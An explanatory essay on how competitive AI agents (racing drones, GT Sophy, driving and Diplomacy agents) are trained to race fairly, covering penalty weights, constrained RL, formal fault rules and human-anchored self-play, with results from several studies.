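Collisions have more serious consequences in drone racing. Geles and colleagues raced their league-trained agents, flying real drones, against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss national champion. All the drones had the same hardware, and each race was three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates.

| Type of flight | Agent flights | Agent completion | Pilot flights | Pilot completion |
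|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| One agent against the pilot | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53.33% |
| Three agents against the pilot | 12 | 91.67% | 4 | 58.33% |

The last row covers four races, each with three agents. Schaepper raced the agents nine times in all, and passed 56 of 105 gates against one agent and 49 of 84 against three. An agent touched his drone in mid-air once, in a one-on-one race. The agents finished ahead of him in all but one race, in which two agents collided with each other and he came second.

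Geles and colleagues examined the flight paths and concluded that Schaepper, who was usually behind, took growing risks to catch up. He often hit a gate or lost control. The agents kept consistent safety margins whether they were leading or trailing. Schaepper likewise said that falling behind at the start often forces a pilot onto riskier lines.

The lap times partly fit this description. Schaepper's best first lap improved from 6.63 seconds alone to 6.06 against one agent. The agents' best first lap slowed from 5.54 seconds alone to 5.76 against him, and to 6.00 when three of them raced him. These are only the best times from different numbers of flights, but they suggest that the agents gave up some speed when racing others.

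To see what the agents had learned, the researchers mapped the value function at four moments during a real overtaking move. They held the opponents in place, placed the agent's drone at different points in a vertical slice of the course, and calculated the expected future reward at each point. Values were low around the opponents and along the paths they were about to fly, and high in clear space that led towards the next gate. The low-value areas moved with the opponents as the agent passed one drone and kept clear of another.

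### Do steady margins mean insensitivity to context?

An agent can keep the same margin whether it is winning or losing and still respond to its opponents. The value maps show that the agents responded to where the other drones were and where they were heading, which determines whether a gap is safe. Being behind doesn't reduce the room that another racer is owed, so keeping a constant margin isn't necessarily the kind of fixed risk posture that fails in the Hawk-Dove game.

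Race position should sometimes affect how much risk a pilot takes. A pilot in last place on the final lap has little to lose by trying a difficult move, as long as it puts nobody else at greater risk. An agent that ignores its position may be safe to fly with but give up places it could have won.

The agents had little reason to take such risks, because they would lose far more reward by crashing than they could gain from a better place. By contrast, the drones that Pasumarti and colleagues rewarded mainly for winning flew faster while a rival was still in the race. The steady margins may therefore come from how the agents' reward weighed crashes against places, although Geles and colleagues attribute them to training among other agents.

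The comparison with human behaviour is weaker still. Schaepper completed all ten of his solo flights but, on average, little more than half of each race. Racing alongside other drones probably contributed to this large drop, but the races differed from the solo flights in more than competitive pressure. He had to follow other drones through a first-person camera view and fly through the air they disturbed. He reported that tightly packed opponents increased his mental workload.

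The agents, by contrast, received the position and velocity of every drone from a motion-capture system. They also almost never trailed the human. When Schaepper flew alone, his best three-lap time was 1.04 seconds slower than the agents' best, and his best first lap was 1.09 seconds slower. Once up to speed, he was nearly as fast, with a best lap of 5.19 seconds to their 5.10. He was therefore likely to fall behind at the start of a race and spend the rest of it chasing.

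When an agent was behind, it was usually following another copy of itself. Geles and colleagues do not report the margins in front and behind separately. Races in which Schaepper started with a lead could have shown whether he became more cautious and whether the agents took more risks to catch him.

Nine races against one pilot are enough to show that these agents could share a course with an expert and crash less often than he did, but not how human pilots in general respond to pressure. A single accident could also greatly change the agents' share of missed gates. In the races with three agents against the pilot, the agents missed 21 of 252 gates, about as many as two drones would miss if they collided halfway through a race.

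### The public versions of GT Sophy

After two exhibition events against leading drivers in 2022, GT Sophy was released to ordinary players in February 2023 in a temporary Gran Turismo 7 mode with four circuits. It now ran on the console, and the developers had trained it to stay within the track edges more than in 2021, when it often put two wheels on the grass. Spranger told Digital Trends that this version was "competitive but polite" and that it would try to overtake but would not "divebomb" players, or lunge up the inside from too far back.

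Players disagreed about whether GT Sophy raced fairly. The reviewer in Gamer Matters' *How’s It Like Racing Against “Superhuman” AI in Gran Turismo 7* found it hard but usually fair, and concluded from replays that most of the contact was the reviewer's own fault. Sometimes the agent went for a gap the reviewer had left, the reviewer closed it, and the agent spun. In the forum thread *Your Experiences With GT Sophy*, one player complained of frequent shunts and divebombs at the higher difficulty levels. Another said the agent backed out when a driver squeezed it towards the edge of the track, but couldn't handle erratic driving or sudden moves.

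These are anecdotes, and players who have just lost a race may not judge contact fairly. But the last complaint is plausible, since GT Sophy had always had trouble with behaviour that its training opponents had not shown. Peter Wurman, the project's leader, confirmed in GTPlanet's *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* (2023) that players had reported "anomalous behaviours" and that the team was trying to improve the training in response. He also said many players compared the agent to their best experiences of racing people online.

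GT Sophy 2.0 became a permanent feature in November 2023, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players choose the cars, tracks, and rates of tyre wear and fuel use. Patrick MacAlpine explained in GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* that the engineers had to add inputs and penalties for tyre wear and fuel use. Each new term in the reward can change the relative weight of collisions, so a new version may not behave as well as an earlier one. Sony AI stated that it had trained version 2.1 to show greater sportsmanship, but gave no collision figures in its announcement.

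Version 3.0 came with a paid PlayStation 5 expansion for *Gran Turismo 7* in December 2025. According to Sony AI, Polyphony Digital called the agent's racing behaviour the most authentic so far. A highly ranked player who reviewed the expansion for DG-Edge described the agent as "aggressive, intelligent, and unpredictable", at least partly as praise. Neither description shows whether version 3.0 causes more or fewer unfair collisions than the agent that raced in 2021.

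Another reviewer, O'Carroll, in *Game review*, called the new version "challenging, aggressive and vindictive" and said this made it just like a human. If the new version looks only about as far ahead as the original did, it would have little reason to retaliate for something that happened a lap earlier. Wurman noticed in 2023 that players often attributed intentions to GT Sophy when it was only reacting to the situation in front of it.

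## Can explicit rules or hard limits replace tuned penalties?

GT Sophy's engineers adjusted the penalty weights, trained an agent and asked test drivers whether its driving was fair. They never stated how much contact they would accept. An engineer could instead set a limit on contact and let the training program find the weight, or write the rules of fair driving as formulas that software can check. Researchers have tried both, but most of their methods replace the penalty weight with another number that has to be tuned.

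### From a weight to a limit

A constrained Markov decision process separates what an agent should achieve from what it should avoid. At each step the agent receives a reward and also a cost, such as 1 for each contact. If R is the expected total reward and C the expected total cost, the task is to

maximise R, subject to C ≤ d

where the designer chooses the limit d. A steward could comment on a limit of one contact every two races more easily than on a penalty weight of 6.

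A common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how much each unit of cost counts against the reward. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, the agent trains on its ordinary reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier is therefore a penalty weight, but the training program adjusts it. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the standard update:

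λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 0.5 contacts per race, λ starts at 40 points and η is 40. If the agent averages 2 contacts per race, λ rises to 40 + 40 × (2 − 0.5) = 100. In the earlier example, where a clean pass was worth 20 points, this lowers the highest chance of contact the agent would accept from 33 per cent to 17 per cent. If its average then drops to 0.25 contacts, λ falls to 90 and the agent can take slightly more risk.

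A limit on contacts could help an agent early in training that a large fixed penalty would have kept away from other cars. An agent that avoids everyone has no contacts, so the penalty weight λ keeps falling until racing is worthwhile again.

The same mechanism can lead agents to use up what the limit permits. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes simulated walking robots with a speed limit, whose joints are divided among several agents. The cost was zero early in training, then grew as the agents used the slack under the cost limit to earn more reward. In one task, the cost exceeded the limit for a time before falling. A racing agent allowed one contact every two races could similarly learn to use that contact to shove a rival and gain a place.

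### What an average leaves out

A limit on average harm can allow severe harm if it is rare. Suppose a light touch counts as 1 unit of harm and a serious crash as 50. An agent that lightly touches a rival in every other race averages 0.5 units per race, and so does one that causes a serious crash once in 100 races, so a limit of 0.5 allows both.

The average also depends on the opponents. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can stay within its limit against its training opponents and exceed it against an unfamiliar one. If the training opponents are reckless and every contact counts toward the limit, their mistakes will raise λ and make the agent more timid.

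A total cost also doesn't show which agent caused the harm. Zheng and colleagues studied this problem in cooperative tasks, such as robots carrying a shared load past an obstacle. If the load hits the obstacle and every robot receives the same penalty, the robots can deadlock. They instead divided the cost according to how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin. In the transport task, this method achieved 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as other constrained methods.

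However, an agent can influence a collision without being at fault. A driver hit from behind might have escaped by accelerating, but a steward would still blame the driver behind. Counting only the contacts that an agent was at fault for would require a fault rule, and that rule would have the loopholes that GT Sophy's engineers found in theirs.

### The worst fraction of outcomes

A risk-sensitive objective gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does. One version, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst fraction of outcomes. In the worst 1 per cent of races, the agent that touches rivals lightly has an average cost of 1, while the one that occasionally crashes has an average of 50. A limit set between those two values would allow the first agent and rule out the second.

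The drawback appears when an agent applies the same fraction to every decision. In the earlier example, where a pass was worth 20 points and contact cost 100, an agent that considers the average over all outcomes should attack if the chance of contact, q, is below 17 per cent. If it considers only the worst fifth of outcomes, and q is no more than 20 per cent, the average becomes

(−100q + 20(0.2 − q)) / 0.2 = 20 − 600q

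The agent should now attack only if q is below 3.3 per cent. Raising the contact penalty from 100 to 580 would have had the same effect, so the agent is likely to become timid again.

GT Sophy could have used an objective of this kind. Sony AI trained it with Quantile Regression Soft Actor-Critic, in which the critic learns a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. But Wurman and colleagues trained the policy on the mean of that distribution, so a rare disaster counted only in proportion to its probability.

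Fixed safety margins have a similar weakness. Jardali, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control*, simulated a racing car whose planner computes a safety margin, h, around each rival. At every step, the planner tries to satisfy

next h ≥ (1 − g) × current h

The car may use up at most 5 per cent of its remaining margin in one step when g = 0.05, and nearly all of it when g = 0.95. The researchers compared six fixed settings with a learned policy that chose g at each step. The table shows the percentage of runs, out of 25 per track, in which the car drove for 200 seconds without colliding or leaving the track.

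| Setting of g | Indianapolis | Kentucky | Laguna Seca | Monza | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 44 | 40 | 68 | 60 | 53 |
| 0.30 | 56 | 44 | 64 | 68 | 58 |
| 0.50 | 44 | 56 | 48 | 84 | 58 |
| 0.70 | 68 | 24 | 56 | 80 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Learned | 72 | 48 | 76 | 72 | 67 |

The most cautious and the boldest fixed settings both failed badly, and the cautious one was no safer. The best fixed setting differed between tracks. The learned policy tended to choose a lower g when rivals were close. It had the best overall result, even though it had trained only at Laguna Seca.

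The learned policy's lead over the best fixed settings is less certain, because 67 against 58 successes in 100 runs could be partly chance. In a smaller test at Laguna Seca, a fixed setting of 0.5 succeeded in 60 per cent of runs and the learned policy in 50 per cent. The learned policy also had its own reward function, with one weight for overtaking and another for collisions and leaving the track, so the designers still had to balance those weights.

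### Limits in a contest

If competing agents each have their own limit, a natural goal is a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can earn more reward without breaking its limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) called the algorithms for finding one "not well-developed".

Wu and colleagues tested several methods in a contest between two four-legged robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing faster on the other is considered at fault for a collision, so the rule would favour a slow robot that stepped into a faster one's path.

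Some robots trained with a penalty for violations, and others with a limit on their expected cost. The proposed method first trains a safety filter, a program that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones, against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. The robot then learns to compete while the filter is on. The table gives the results of a simulated tournament.

| Training method | Games won | Games without a violation |
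|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8% | 75.9% |
| Limit, enforced by constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 65.3% |
| Limit, enforced by a Lagrange multiplier | 37.2% | 69.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier, with the filter added after training | 44.6% | 91.5% |
| Filter present throughout training | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Both limits did worse than the ordinary penalty in this game, although the researchers tried several settings for them. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, robots trained with the multiplier won more often than those trained with the penalty (63.0 against 51.4 per cent), so neither approach was better in general. Adding the filter after training made the robots safer but not much more competitive, because they kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

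Wu and colleagues also had real robots play the attack-and-defence game against a person, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with constrained policy optimisation committed a violation in every trial as the attacker. It committed none as the defender, but it moved passively and never stopped the person from scoring. The robot trained with the filter succeeded in seven of the ten trials in each role, with two violations in attack and one in defence.

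Ten trials per role is a small test, but the contrast resembles GT Sophy's first public event, when the agent pushed too hard in some situations and gave way too easily in others. The filter helps with falls, boundaries and collisions because a program can measure how close each one is, but it has no similar measure of whether a rival deserved more room.

### Sportsmanship as logic

In *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025) wrote two rules of racing etiquette as logical conditions. Both apply to the defender, the car in front, and depend on whether it is blocking the attacker behind. The defender counts as blocking if the sideways distance between the cars is no more than a car's width.

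The one-motion rule allows the defender one move to block. The program finds a violation if there are four successive moments at which the defender is

not blocking → blocking → not blocking → blocking

The enough-space rule protects an attacker who is passing along the edge of the track. If the attacker is within a car's width of the edge and more than 1.5 metres per second faster than a defender who is not blocking, the defender breaks the rule by blocking later.

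These conditions are either true or false, so a planner has no gradient to follow towards compliance. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the problem into two games. In the upper game, the cars take turns choosing whether to aim for the left or right side of the track, and a tree search looks for each car's best choice given the other's replies. In the lower game, the program works out the resulting paths by adjusting each car's path in turn until neither car can do better, while keeping their centres at least 1.8 metres apart. It then checks the paths against the rules and returns a score to the upper game.

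The defender's score is 1.1 times its own progress in metres, minus the attacker's progress, minus 15 if it breaks a rule. Sportsmanship therefore still depends on a penalty weight, while the minimum distance is a hard limit. In the main scenarios, the attacker's top speed is 2 metres per second higher than the defender's, so a block can hold it back by about 12 metres at most over the six-second planning horizon. A penalty of 15 outweighs that, but it might not if blocking gained the defender more.

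The researchers varied which driver knew the rules and simulated 50 starting positions for each combination. An attacker who knew a rule expected the defender to obey it, and a defender who knew it faced the penalty. For the simulations on a straight, the table shows the attacker's average lead at the end and the share of frames in which the defender was breaking the rule.

| Who knows the rule | One-motion: lead | One-motion: violations | Enough-space: lead | Enough-space: violations |
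|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both | 4.27 m | 0% | 1.46 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

On average, the faster car got ahead only when both drivers knew the rule. An attacker that did not know the one-motion rule expected a second block and stayed behind, even though the defender would have let it through. The arrival cue in the Hawk-Dove game similarly helps only players who expect others to follow it. Under the enough-space rule, an uninformed attacker sometimes benefited by accident, because it was already near the edge when the defender held back.

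The conditions also have a gap because they depend on the cars' relative positions, not on which car moved. If an attacker weaves behind a defender driving in a straight line, the defender appears to block twice and breaks the one-motion rule. The attacker's score includes a small penalty for inconsistent choices, which discourages weaving in the simulation, but a learning agent with a different reward might discover this tactic.

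A kart-racing comparison suggests that explicit rules add only a little to penalties. In *Hierarchical Control for Cooperative Teams in Competitive Autonomous Racing*, Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues (2022) raced teams of two simulated karts. One team combined a learned driving policy with a planner that encoded the same limits on lane changes and following distance as the researchers' head-to-head version. Another used only learning, with similar rewards and penalties.

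Each team took part in 384 races. The team with the planner won 254 and the other won 224, but they averaged almost the same number of at-fault collisions and illegal lane changes combined, at 1.61 and 1.67 per race. Other controllers in the study penalized merely being near another kart, and they often conceded close battles.

### A formal account of blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a more complete attempt to define fault, designed for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

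The best-known part is the distance that a car must keep from the one ahead:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to react, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The car in front is assumed to brake no harder than B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

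If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the car behind needs a gap of about 79 metres.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and what each driver must do depends on which one became too short last. If the cars were already side by side, the danger arose from sideways movement, so any car moving towards the other must stop doing so. If one was following the other, the car behind must brake. A driver who fails to respond as required is responsible for the accident. A driver who swerves into a neighbour's path is therefore at fault, even if the neighbour's car is behind.

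Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that cars on a road with parallel lanes never collide if they all respond properly and the assumptions about braking and acceleration hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved the following-distance part with a computer theorem prover.

The main criticism concerns those assumptions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that road conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety and still leave cars enough freedom to drive. In the example, if the car behind can count on braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the required gap grows from 79 to 119 metres. If it makes no assumption about how hard the car in front can brake, it must treat that car as stationary and leave 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme assumptions would keep traffic from flowing normally. The freezing robot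 had a similar problem, because its predictions left it nowhere to go.

Racing leaves even less room. At 80 metres per second, a driver who takes a quarter of a second to react would need a gap of at least 20 metres, even if both cars braked equally well. Drivers who want a slipstream often follow much more closely.

A racing version of RSS would need different numbers. Its formulas could define the limit precisely, but somebody would have to decide which risks are reasonable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating assertive driving, which is acceptable, from aggressive driving, which is not, and calls both ideas social because they depend on what a particular society accepts.

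### Changing conduct without retraining

The methods above mostly shape an agent during training or plan its moves from scratch. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead modified the original GT Sophy while it was driving, to keep the car off the grass at the edge of the track. They had access to GT Sophy's policy but not to its reward or value function.

At each step, the program uses GT Sophy's policy and a learned model of the car to plan a short sequence of actions. It then tries many random variations on this plan and gives each a score:

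score = extra reward + w × log(probability that GT Sophy would choose these actions)

The extra reward discourages leaving the course. The second term sharply lowers the score of actions that GT Sophy would almost never take, and w sets how closely the program keeps to the original driving style. The program averages the variations, weighting high-scoring ones much more heavily, and repeats the process at the next step.

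GT Sophy's probabilities indirectly reflect what it learned to value, including consequences beyond the end of the short plan. When the researchers removed this term, the car left the track at the first corner. They note that an agent rewarded only for staying on the course could also succeed by not moving.

The table shows averages over 30 laps.

| Driver | Lap time | Steps off course per lap |
|---|---|---|
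| Original GT Sophy | 117.77 s | 93.13 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.34 s | 9.03 |
| Residual-MPPI with a refined car model | 122.93 s | 4.43 |
| Additional reinforcement learning | 130.00 s | 0.87 |

The refined version removed about 95 per cent of the off-course steps and made the car roughly five seconds slower. More training removed almost all of them, but the new policy was very conservative and lost more than 12 seconds a lap.

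Sony AI says that the method needs as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for the additional training. But those 100 laps only refined a car model that Wang and colleagues had already trained on about 2,000 laps. The total is still less than 3 per cent of 80,000, and after 2,000 laps the policy that relied on additional training could not yet complete a lap.

The experiment tested whether the car stayed on the course, not how it treated rivals. To make GT Sophy more considerate with the same method, engineers would need a model that predicts how other drivers react and an extra reward that describes fair conduct towards them.

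## Can an agent learn the norm from people instead of from engineers?

People could supply both the description of fair conduct and the model of other drivers. Their judgements of an agent's driving show what they consider fair, and recordings of their own driving show how they react and when they give way. The judgements and recordings may conflict, because people sometimes drive in ways they would criticise in others.

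### From a sentence to a reward function

GT Sophy's engineers had too few labelled collisions to train a classifier that assigned blame. It is easier to watch two drives and say which was better, and Ma and colleagues built a system for designing rewards around such comparisons. They gave it the goal to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then went through four rounds of the same steps:

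1. A language model, GPT-4o, proposed reward terms in English, wrote them as code and set their weights. It produced ten reward functions in this way.
2. A filter kept the five that agreed best with the comparisons from earlier rounds.
3. The program trained one agent with each of the five.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, which can interpret images, compared the agents two at a time and chose the better one in each of the ten pairs.
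5. One of the researchers watched the agent that came out on top and wrote comments on its driving. GPT-4o used these comments to revise that agent's reward function in the next round.

To turn the ten choices into a ranking, the system gives each agent a strength, s, and assumes that a judge prefers agent A to agent B with probability

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The program uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons, to estimate the strengths that best explain the observed choices. Under this model, an agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75 per cent of comparisons.

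Such a ranking is only relative. If all five agents barge their rivals off the road, one of them still ranks first, and only the written comments can show that it is unacceptable. The four-lap recordings also lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but GPT-4.1 received only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ended sooner, so a shove on the third lap could not affect its choice.

### What the results measure

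Ma and colleagues ran the whole process ten times for each of three versions of the system. The final agents drove four-lap races, starting in last place against 19 cars controlled by the game's built-in AI. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version of the system | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
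|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments seem to have mattered more than the wider search. Without them, later reward functions tended to get worse, and most of the final agents touched other cars or left the course too much. But the prompt told the language model not to label any behaviour as good or bad, so the experiment compared a person's criticism with a neutral description. It doesn't show what a model could do if asked to criticise the driving.

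Contact time is also a rough measure of sportsmanship. It rises when a rival hits the agent from behind, but stays at zero if the agent forces a rival onto the grass without touching it. Because the limits came from GT Sophy, an agent is valid if it does no worse than GT Sophy on these two measures, and any misconduct within GT Sophy's record was acceptable here too. The earlier experiment on practice opponents also suggests that clean races against the game's uniform built-in cars are weak evidence of how an agent would treat a person who brakes early.

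The researchers compared GPT-4.1's choices with those of ten people who knew the game. Two people who judged the same pair of drives agreed 78.54 per cent of the time, and the model agreed with people 74.14 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model relied mainly on numerical data about the cars. When it had only the video, as the people did, its agreement with them fell to 62.96 per cent. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at following a race on video.

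These figures do not isolate sportsmanship, because the instruction asked for wins as well as good conduct, and the pairs came from partly trained agents that could differ greatly in speed. Two judges may agree just because one car was much slower. A better test would pair drives with similar results but different treatment of rivals, such as a clean pass and a pass that squeezed the other car to the edge of the track.

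This process still produces a reward function with weights. All 200 reward functions that the researchers analysed had terms for collisions and leaving the track, and 59 per cent rewarded clean overtaking. But 55 per cent rewarded staying near the centre line, a reward that had kept an earlier video-game agent from taking the best line. The person no longer has to write the formula, but an agent can still find its loopholes, and somebody has to notice and comment on them.

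### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

GT Sophy learned without any recordings of human driving. An agent doesn't need human data in a two-player zero-sum game, because self-play, if it converges, produces a policy no opponent can exploit. In traffic, as in the Hawk-Dove game with its two opposite arrival rules, several conventions may work equally well, and the rewards alone don't determine which one a group will learn.

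*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed this with ten agents moving around a grid. Each earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In some of the 20 training runs, the agents learned to keep left, and in others to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but an agent placed in a group with the opposite convention earned much less.

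The researchers then trained new agents both to maximise reward and to give a high probability to actions observed in the group they were going to join. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for the agents to learn to drive on the group's side of the road, though far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone. The agents could learn from the reward how to reach a goal without crashing, so they needed the observations only to choose between two workable conventions.

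A second task allows more conventions. A speaker has 20 symbols and must tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Speakers and listeners from separate training runs could not communicate, but a listener did well if it had also seen some examples of how its future partner used the symbols.

Observations can even lead an agent to a convention that self-play misses. In a version of the game Stag Hunt, an agent earned 1 point for collecting a plant, and two agents earned 5 each if they reached a stag together. Early in training, an agent that went to the stag rarely found a partner there, so agents trained by ordinary self-play learned to collect plants in every run. New agents often learned to hunt the stag when they were given a moderate number of observations of an agent that hunted.

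In all three tasks, no agent gained by departing from the convention once the others followed it. Lerer and Peysakhovich left cases where agents' interests partly conflict to future work. Racing is such a case, because a defender who should leave a rival room can keep its position by closing the gap.

Driving experiments without human data show a similar gap between what works and what people expect. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no penalty for driving past a stop sign. They then reviewed 117 violations in a separate simulator that required a stop. In 62 per cent, the agent had no other car to give way to. In another 24 per cent, it stopped for another car, but not at the sign. The agents had learned the part of the rule that prevents crashes, but not to stop when the road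 is empty.

### Reward minus a distance from people

Researchers can build human conduct into the training objective by subtracting a penalty for behaving differently from people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, start with an anchor policy, τ, trained to predict what a human driver would do. The agent's own policy, π, then maximises the expected sum of

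γᵗ × reward − λ × D

over the time steps t, where λ sets how strongly the anchor pulls and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σₐ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/π(a))

The sum runs over all possible actions a. If people waiting at a junction let the other car go 90 per cent of the time, an agent that does the same has D = 0. For an agent that lets it go half the time, D is 0.37, and for one that lets it go 10 per cent of the time, D is 1.76. The program that kept GT Sophy off the grass had a similar term, but it kept the car close to GT Sophy's driving style instead of a human one.

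Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained the anchor on only 30 minutes of driving recorded by Waymo's autonomous vehicles. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise. Its run ended if it collided or left the road. The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes, either with copies of an agent controlling every car or with one agent among cars that replayed recorded human driving.

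| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed people | Goals reached among replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.11% | 14.40% | 43.95% |
| Self-play only | 8.94% | 27.30% | 67.40% |
| Self-play with the human anchor | 6.40% | 14.65% | 76.30% |

Agents trained by plain self-play collided three times as often among people as among copies of themselves. The anchor roughly halved their collisions with people, from 24.20 to 10.10 per cent in the 200 scenes used for training. The imitation-only agent collided about as rarely as the anchored one in the new scenes, but it often drove off the road and reached its goal less than half the time. The researchers reviewed 50 scenes and found that anchored agents kept more distance from other cars and drove more like the people around them.

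A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the agent does, so it can hit an agent that has done nothing wrong. For this reason, the follow-up by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, counted at-fault collisions separately. It also used far more self-play, equivalent to about 60 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. Adding ten minutes of human driving reduced this to 1.4 per cent, 30 minutes to 0.7 and three hours to 0.6. Thirty hours brought no further improvement. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes.

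The remaining collisions were also less severe. Across the 10,000 test scenes, plain self-play produced about 50 at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, and the anchored agents produced one. The anchored agents left longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the unanchored agents. This was closer to the pace of the recorded drivers, so timidity alone does not explain it. However, anchoring also made the agents leave the road more often, in 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored agents' at-fault collision rate was between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

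Tests with replayed drivers can expose an aggressive agent, but they can't show how people would take advantage of a timid one. The recorded drivers' behavior is fixed, so it doesn't change when a car always backs off, a pattern that people did discover at the one-lane bridge. GT Sophy's engineers had to deal with both aggression and timidity.

Other studies vary the anchor or the task. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model of human traffic as the anchor, which raised a standard score for realistic driving from 0.710 to 0.741. The imitation model behind the anchor scored 0.766 but ran about ten times more slowly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) applies the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Agents that only imitated people scored zero in 70.92 per cent of three-player games, and anchored reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.27 per cent.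 The agents played with copies of themselves, so the result shows greater skill but not better cooperation with people.

### A competitive case: Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to racing because its players need each other but each wants to win. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A player can order a unit to support another player's move, and hardly anyone wins without such help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to show through their moves whom they want to work with.

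Before human anchoring, a self-play agent called DORA had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without any human data. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament of the full game that included DORA and two anchored agents, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was.

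| Player | Rank among 43 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

An equal share for seven players would be about 14 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, but its lead over DORA is clear. One expert who reviewed the games wrote that DORA had "a habit of attacking too many people at once" and did not account for them turning against it. Another thought it failed to allow for vindictiveness. DORA had practised against opponents that always made the rational reply, which made it too aggressive for games with people.

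The agent had to stay anchored to human play during training. An agent that started from human play and then continued with ordinary self-play drifted from human conventions and scored 15 per cent against a mixed group of programs, while the Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 per cent.

Bakhtin and colleagues reverse the order of the two policies in the divergence, which penalises an agent more for doing things that people almost never do. Suppose people take some action once in 1,000 similar situations and the agent takes it 200 times. The driving formula gives a divergence of 0.22, while their Diplomacy formula gives 0.88. The Diplomacy formula seems the more natural choice for an agent that should avoid foul moves.

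It also has a simple solution. Once the agent's planning has settled, the probability of an action is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's expected value. Suppose people attack a helpful neighbour in 10 per cent of positions like the current one. If attacking and holding back are worth the same, the agent attacks 10 per cent of the time too. If attacking is worth more by an amount equal to λ, the figure rises to 23 per cent, and if it is worth five times λ more, to 94 per cent.

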